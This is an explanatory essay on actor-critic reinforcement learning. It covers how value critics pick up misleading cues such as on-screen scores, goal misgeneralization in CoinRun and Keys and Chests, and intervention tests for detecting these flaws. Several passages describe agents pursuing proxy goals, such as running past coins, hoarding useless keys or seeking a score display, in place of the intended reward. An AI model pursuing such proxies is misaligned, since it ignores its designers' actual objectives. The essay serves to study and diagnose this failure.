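Most agents trained with an actor and a critic act without consulting the critic, so none of these errors affects their choices. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) note in *Don't throw away your value model!* that most researchers and engineers deploy only the policy after training a language model with PPO. Many never save or release the critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, calls the critic "a learned measuring instrument" rather than a second agent.

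The critic may receive information that the actor never gets. In *Look Forward to Walk Backward* (2026), a paper on a walking robot, the actor uses only signals that will be available after deployment, while the critic gets privileged inputs during training. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that designers can give the critic any extra signal that depends on the environment's state without biasing the policy updates. A designer could therefore show the score to the critic and hide it from the actor. Changing the score would then change the value reading, but the actor could not respond to the change.

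A critic's errors can still matter if training continues after the display changes. With the counter starting at 100, an advantage calculated from complete returns is 100 too high at every step, whatever the agent does. The error favours no action on average, but it is so much larger than real differences of a point or less that the updates become very noisy until the critic adjusts.

Errors that vary between environments can do more damage, as with the averaged critic for the two Ninja levels. Liu and colleagues add that such a critic can reinforce mediocre runs, which may be plentiful in easy environments, while good runs in hard environments are rare. Discarding the critic after training doesn't undo its effect on the policy.

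Some errors do not harm learning because the policy never visits the situations where they occur. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent whose value estimates were too high for unfamiliar actions. The policy still learned the right behaviour because it chose from a narrow range of actions and so rarely used those estimates in training. At that setting, the errors could mislead only an observer. When the researchers encouraged the policy to try a wider range of actions, training used the bad estimates more often, and they could spiral upwards and disrupt learning.

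### Agents that choose by value

Q-learning agents such as DQN act on their value estimates, so a false score can change what they do. The choice changes only if the score affects some estimates more than others, because the agent compares actions within a single observation, and the displayed score is the same for all of them.

Suppose an agent estimates the value of action A as 10 − score and of action B as 9 − score. Changing the score from 4 to 8 lowers the estimates from 6 and 5 to 2 and 1, and the agent still chooses A. If the estimate for B is instead 7 − 0.5 × score, the same change lowers the estimates from 6 and 5 to 2 and 3, and the agent switches to B.

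Planning agents are more exposed because they compare future states in which the display may differ. If one door leads to cell 2 with a score of 8 and another leads to cell 8 with a score of 2, a planner that values each state as "10 minus score" takes the second door and collects 2 points instead of 8.

Even a constant shift can mislead a planner if one of its options ends the episode. The value after the episode ends is known to be zero, so the shift doesn't affect that option. The next table gives two examples for a planner that looks one step ahead and adds the immediate reward to the value reading for the next state.

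| Situation | Option that continues | Option that ends the episode | Choice | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter starts at 100, agent at the start | Walk on: 1 + (10 − 101) = −90 | Quit: 0 | Quit | 10 |
| Counter frozen at 0, agent before the last cell | Wait: 0 + 10 = 10 | Finish: 1 | Wait forever | 1 |

PPO-MCTS, a method from Liu, Cohen and colleagues, reuses a language model's critic in this way. It explores possible continuations of a text, scores the unfinished ones with the critic, and chooses the next token based on which branches the search visited most. It scores finished texts with the actual reward instead. If the critic's estimates were all too low, finishing would therefore look better than continuing, just as low estimates made quitting look better in the corridor.

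The critic was useful in familiar conditions. When the model had to continue a text with a given sentiment, PPO-MCTS raised the success rate by 34 percentage points for positive sentiment and 26 for negative, compared with sampling from the policy alone. The experiments did not test cases where a cue stops tracking the reward, so these gains don't show how the search would behave with a misleading critic.

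*DriveZero* (2026) applies the idea to driving. Its software simulates several possible first actions a short way ahead and ranks them using rewards and the critic's estimates. The policy's most probable action is always a candidate, which makes the search more cautious, but it can still rank a worse action higher. A critic error would cancel out if it were the same for every candidate, but it could change how the car drives if it depended on where each action leads.

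### When the critic and the policy disagree

A critic's readings can also be a poor guide to what the policy will do. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall, then moved it to random places.

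The agents usually ignored the moved coin and ran to the end of the level. To find out what affected the critic's estimates, the researchers averaged them for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, while the coin made no discernible difference.

Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through, even though the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. An observer relying on that estimate might have predicted that the agent would stop there, or turn back after passing through. They conclude that the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall.

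The experiment clearly shows that the policy was not heading for the place with the highest value reading. It is weaker evidence that the critic had a goal of its own. In training, an agent beside the wall was about to collect 10 points, so a critic that only predicts reward should give its highest estimates there. Agents also could not pass the wall during training, so training never rewarded the actor for turning back and gave the critic no data about the other side.

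The critic's insensitivity to the coin isn't entirely an error either, because value depends on the policy. If an agent will run past a coin in the middle of a level, the coin adds little to its expected return. But the high estimate at a wall with no coin is an error, because no reward remains there.

Saliency maps are further evidence that an actor and a critic can depend on different information. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) made separate maps for the two outputs of a shared network and found that the brightest regions were generally very different. In Breakout, the actor's map came to highlight the ball and paddle, while the critic's highlighted the corner where the agent would dig its tunnel. IDAAC separates the two deliberately, by training its policy network to discard information about time that its value network keeps.

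### Does the agent want a high score?

If an agent's value estimate depends on the score, raising the score may be one of the agent's goals, in the sense that it would act to raise it even if doing so earned no reward. Or the score may only help the network predict the reward that the agent will earn from something else.

The value function "10 minus score" is compatible with either interpretation. Its estimate falls as the score rises, but that doesn't rule out a desire for a high score. An agent that wanted the number to increase, and expected it to stop at 10, would also expect less further increase as the score rose. Ordinary play doesn't distinguish the two interpretations, because every step that earns a point also raises the display.

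To separate the two, suppose the agent is at cell 4 with a score of 4, and can spend one step pressing a button that adds 5 to the displayed score but gives no reward. The table shows how a one-step planner would rate its options, depending on what it counts as reward and how it estimates value.

| Counted as reward | Value function | Press the button | Walk on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points earned | 10 − score | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 | Walk on |
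| Points earned | 10 − position | 0 + 6 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 | Either |
| Change in display | 10 − position | 5 + 6 = 11 | 1 + 5 = 6 | Press |
| Change in display | 10 − score | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 | Either |

The planner in the first row uses the score for prediction and avoids the button because pressing it makes the future look worse. In the third row, the value function ignores the score, yet the planner presses the button because it counts a change in the display as reward. Using the score to estimate value is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for pursuing the score. A reward model that responds to the changing digits, as in Seaquest, can lead to this behaviour more directly.

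A trained policy that doesn't plan would need some experience of what the button does before the button test, because an agent that has never seen the button has no reason to press it, whatever its goal. Detours to press the button in unfamiliar layouts, at the expense of real points, would then be good evidence that the agent pursues the displayed score. If a false score changed its value estimates but not its choices, the evidence would favour the view that it uses the score only for prediction. The false scores in Amidar did change behaviour, but the agent had no way to raise the displayed score without earning points, so those results can't settle which view is right.

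Langosco and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the button test. In Keys and Chests, the agent moves through a maze and earns a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. Test levels reversed that ratio, which made half of the keys useless, but the agents routinely went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest.

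The game shows collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and occasionally an agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach these icons instead of opening the remaining chests. This is unusually direct evidence of an agent moving towards a display and not just using it for information. But the icons look like keys, and the network may have failed to distinguish them from keys in the maze, so this doesn't show that the agent was trying to get a larger inventory.

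*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar environment and examines which levels can reveal an agent's goal. It compares the true goal of opening chests with a false goal that also rewards collecting keys. With 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to much the same behaviour, so success reveals almost nothing about which goal the agent has learned. With 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent pursuing the false goal usually makes long detours for keys it can't use.

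Even a consistent detour might come from a habit. Langosco and colleagues test for this by comparing how well two types of explanation predict an agent's path. In the first, the agent is heading for some goal. In the second, it follows a fixed rule linking what is in front of it to its next move. They tested the method on constructed paths in a small grid, scoring each explanation by its negative log-probability, where lower is better. For paths to the place where the goal used to be, goal explanations scored 14.1 and fixed rules scored 30. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the scores were 72 and 69, respectively.

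The method could not distinguish between "earn points", "raise the display" and "always step forward" in the ordinary corridor, because all three predict the same path. It is also hard to apply to larger environments, since it requires a list of possible goals and the probability of each path under each goal.

### A test procedure

A researcher who can edit the environment can test for misleading cues without deciding what the agent wants. The researcher first lists everything that rose or fell with progress in training, such as the score, the clock, the scenery and the agent's position. The researcher then changes each cue while holding the task state fixed, changes the task state while holding the cues fixed, and compares the value readings with the returns the agent earns.

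As an example, suppose that a critic for the corridor game computes

V = 10 − 0.6 × score − 0.3 × position − 0.1 × clock

The researcher doesn't know this formula and sees only the readings. For now, assume that the policy always walks forward whatever the display shows.

| Test | Position | Score | Clock | Reading | Measured return | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.0 | 6 | 0 |
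| Later ordinary state | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2.0 | 2 | 0 |
| Change only the score | 4 | 8 | 4 | 3.6 | 6 | −2.4 |
| Change only the clock | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 6 | −0.4 |
| Change only the position | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4.8 | 2 | +2.8 |
| First door | 2 | 8 | 5 | 4.1 | 8 | −3.9 |
| Second door | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5.9 | 2 | +3.9 |

The critic makes no error in ordinary states, so tests on normal play would find nothing wrong. Changing one thing at a time shows that the reading falls by 0.6 per displayed point and 0.1 per tick, although neither affects the return. The reading falls by only 0.3 per cell, while the return falls by 1, so the critic gives the agent's position less than a third of the weight it should have.

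The last two rows check whether the errors could change a choice. A planner would take the second door and lose 6 points. If both doors led to the same displayed score, it would choose correctly, although the critic's values for them would differ by 1.8 points instead of 6. With these weights, the ranking reverses only if the better door's displayed score is more than 3 points higher than the other's. For an agent that acts without its critic, the researcher should also record the policy's action probabilities in every row, because the readings alone can't show whether its behaviour would change.

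A real network may not respond to each cue separately, so the researcher should repeat the changes from several starting states and also change cues in combination. Many game agents receive the last four frames, so the researcher should edit the score in all four, because changing only the latest would look like a sudden jump. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes work badly for agents with memory, which may carry information from one test into the next.

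Changing the task state without altering anything else is harder than changing a number. Atrey and colleagues call an intervention "fat-hand" if it also alters something else that matters. For example, moving an agent to a new position may also bring it closer to an enemy. The value reading might then change because of the enemy, and the researcher could mistake this for sensitivity to progress. Cycle-VOC, the test that plays robot videos forwards and then backwards, partly avoids this problem by reusing the same frames.

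### Comparing readings with returns

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the values a DQN agent predicted in Amidar with the returns it went on to earn. They define the value estimate error as the predicted value minus the return. Using their own version of the game, they made small changes to its state, such as removing an enemy, moving the player's starting point or marking a few passages as already covered.

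The agent's estimates of its return had small errors spread evenly around zero in normal play, but they were consistently too high in the altered states. Marking passages as covered leaves the player at least as close to finishing the level, yet in one example marking a single passage cut the agent's reward to about a tenth of the usual amount. After some of the changes, the agent mostly stood still and often died without covering any passages.

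Larger value errors went with lower rewards, which Witty and colleagues interpret as a link between estimating value and choosing actions. But part of this relationship is automatic, because if the estimate stays the same while the agent plays worse, the error grows by the amount of lost return. The result shows that the readings gave no warning of the collapse, but not that wrong readings caused it. The changes also affected the game itself and not just the display, so the result doesn't measure how much the agent relied on the score.

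A false cue can also change the agent's actions, which complicates the comparison. Suppose the actor in the corridor game stops walking whenever the display shows 10. If a new corridor starts with a carried-over score of 10, the agent will earn nothing, and the critic's reading of 0 will be correct. A researcher should therefore measure the return with the false score still on the screen. To find how much of the change comes from the agent's behaviour, the researcher can measure the return again while the agent repeats the actions it would have taken with the true score.

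The measured return must also use the same discount factor, limits on reward size and treatment of timeouts as the return the critic learned to predict.

Returns from single episodes often vary too much to serve as a reference. *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) instead averages the return over 64 runs for each of 128 state-action pairs. In each run, the agent is forced to take the given action and then continues normally. Averaging 64 independent runs reduces the random error to an eighth of the variation between single runs, so if returns typically vary by 4 points, the average is accurate to about half a point.

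They repeated the test at six levels, moving gradually from actions in the training data to random ones. Disagreement between two critics generally rose with their prediction error. The rank correlation was 0.943, which with only six levels means that one neighbouring pair was out of order. Such disagreement could serve as a warning when returns are too hard to measure, but it would miss a cue that both critics rely on. Two critics that both compute "10 minus score" agree in every row of the corridor table, however wrong they are.

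### What saliency maps can add

Saliency maps can help with the first step of the procedure by suggesting cues a researcher might not have thought of. Greydanus and colleagues tested how well they do this when the right answer is known. They added a few pixels at the top of Atari frames to encode an expert agent's most likely action. One set of agents learned to copy the expert's actions from these frames. A control set had the same training but with random extra pixels, so it had to use the game itself.

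Both sets of agents played at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. In all three games tested, the saliency maps showed that only the agents with useful hints depended strongly on the extra pixels.

The researchers also showed videos of two Breakout agents to 31 students. Without saliency maps, 35.5% picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy, and 48.4% picked the agent that used the hints. With the maps, 58.1% picked the control agent and 25.8% picked the hint-using agent.

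This is good evidence that a saliency map can reveal a shortcut that isn't apparent from an agent's behaviour. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the hints fully revealed the answer and appeared in a fixed place, and the researchers had control agents for comparison. The agents also learned by imitation, so the experiment tests a saliency map of the policy, not of a value estimate.

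Like Zahavy and colleagues' maps, these also leave out the direction of an effect. Greydanus and colleagues blur a small region and calculate half the squared change in the output:

saliency = ½ (V − V′)²

V is the value estimate for the original frame, and V′ is the estimate for the blurred one. A rise of 2 and a fall of 2 in the estimate both give a saliency of 2.

More recent work found that the choice of saliency method can affect how important the score appears. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up the saliency falling on each object in a game and tracked the totals during training. They mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the network to divide the output among the inputs that contributed to it. They repeated their main analyses with a blurring method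 and two methods based on tiny changes in each pixel.

In a custom version of Pong, the other three methods gave the agent's displayed score a noticeably larger share of attention than LRP did. Beylier and colleagues suggest that these methods produce less focused maps, so some of the paddle's saliency may spill onto the score when the agent's paddle is near the top of the screen. The methods did agree about which ball the agents attended to most, so their disagreement affects conclusions about the score more than conclusions about the balls.

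An agent's attention can shift during training, which a single map doesn't show. In Pong, the agents attended first to the scores, then to the ball, the opponent's paddle and finally their own paddle. In Breakout, attention to the score also fell early in training, before performance had noticeably improved. A score that is bright on a half-trained agent's map may therefore have much less influence on the fully trained agent.

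Beylier and colleagues also checked some of their maps against behaviour. Changing the colour of the bricks in Breakout severely reduced the performance of DQN and a related algorithm, both of which placed about 60% of their attention on the bricks. A2C and PPO, which placed about 20% there, were largely unaffected. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks had no measurable effect on any of the four algorithms.

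That last result doesn't show that the agents ignored the score, because the digits were still correct. An agent that relies on them could play normally as long as it can recognise them in the new colour. The researchers measured performance, not value estimates. For A2C and PPO, they calculated attention at a layer that the actor and critic share, so the totals can't show which of the two used the score.

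### Why covering the score can mislead

Covering the score to see whether the value reading changes can be a misleading test of whether a network uses the score, because a network that has always received digits there has never learned how to respond to a blank. Suppose a network that computes "10 minus score" responds to a blank as it would to a 0. At cell 4, where the score is 4, covering it raises the reading from 6 to 10. At cell 0, where the score is 0, covering it changes nothing, so the network seems not to use the score. If the network responded to a blank as it would to an 8, the same test would lower the reading at both cells.

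Atrey and colleagues point out that editing pixels can produce images that the game never would, and the network's output for those images may not be meaningful. Greydanus and colleagues chose blurring over a plain grey square for a related reason. A square removes information, but it also adds new edges and a new colour.

Image classifiers provide direct evidence of the problem. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes convolutional networks that misclassified pictures when any small part was covered. They seemed to respond to the pattern of the mask rather than to what was still visible. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), covering unimportant parts of medical images pushed a network's predictions towards "healthy" although the tumours were still visible. The paper proposes correcting the network's outputs for this shift.

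*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) explains that people expect an explanation to show how a network learned to use a feature as evidence. If the test uses unfamiliar inputs, the result also depends on how the network happens to respond to them, which training did little to determine.

Replacing the score with another valid number avoids leaving a blank rectangle, and trying several numbers shows the direction and size of the effect. The screen is still somewhat unfamiliar, because a score of 8 never appeared at cell 4 in training, though both were common separately. As in Amidar, a control would be an equally large change to something irrelevant, such as a displayed high score that never varied with progress.

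A better test produces the mismatch under the game's own rules. For instance, in a corridor with a few bonus cells worth 3 points, the agent would reach cell 4 with a score of 8. The bonus cells should all lie behind the agent at that point, so that the points still to come remain the same.
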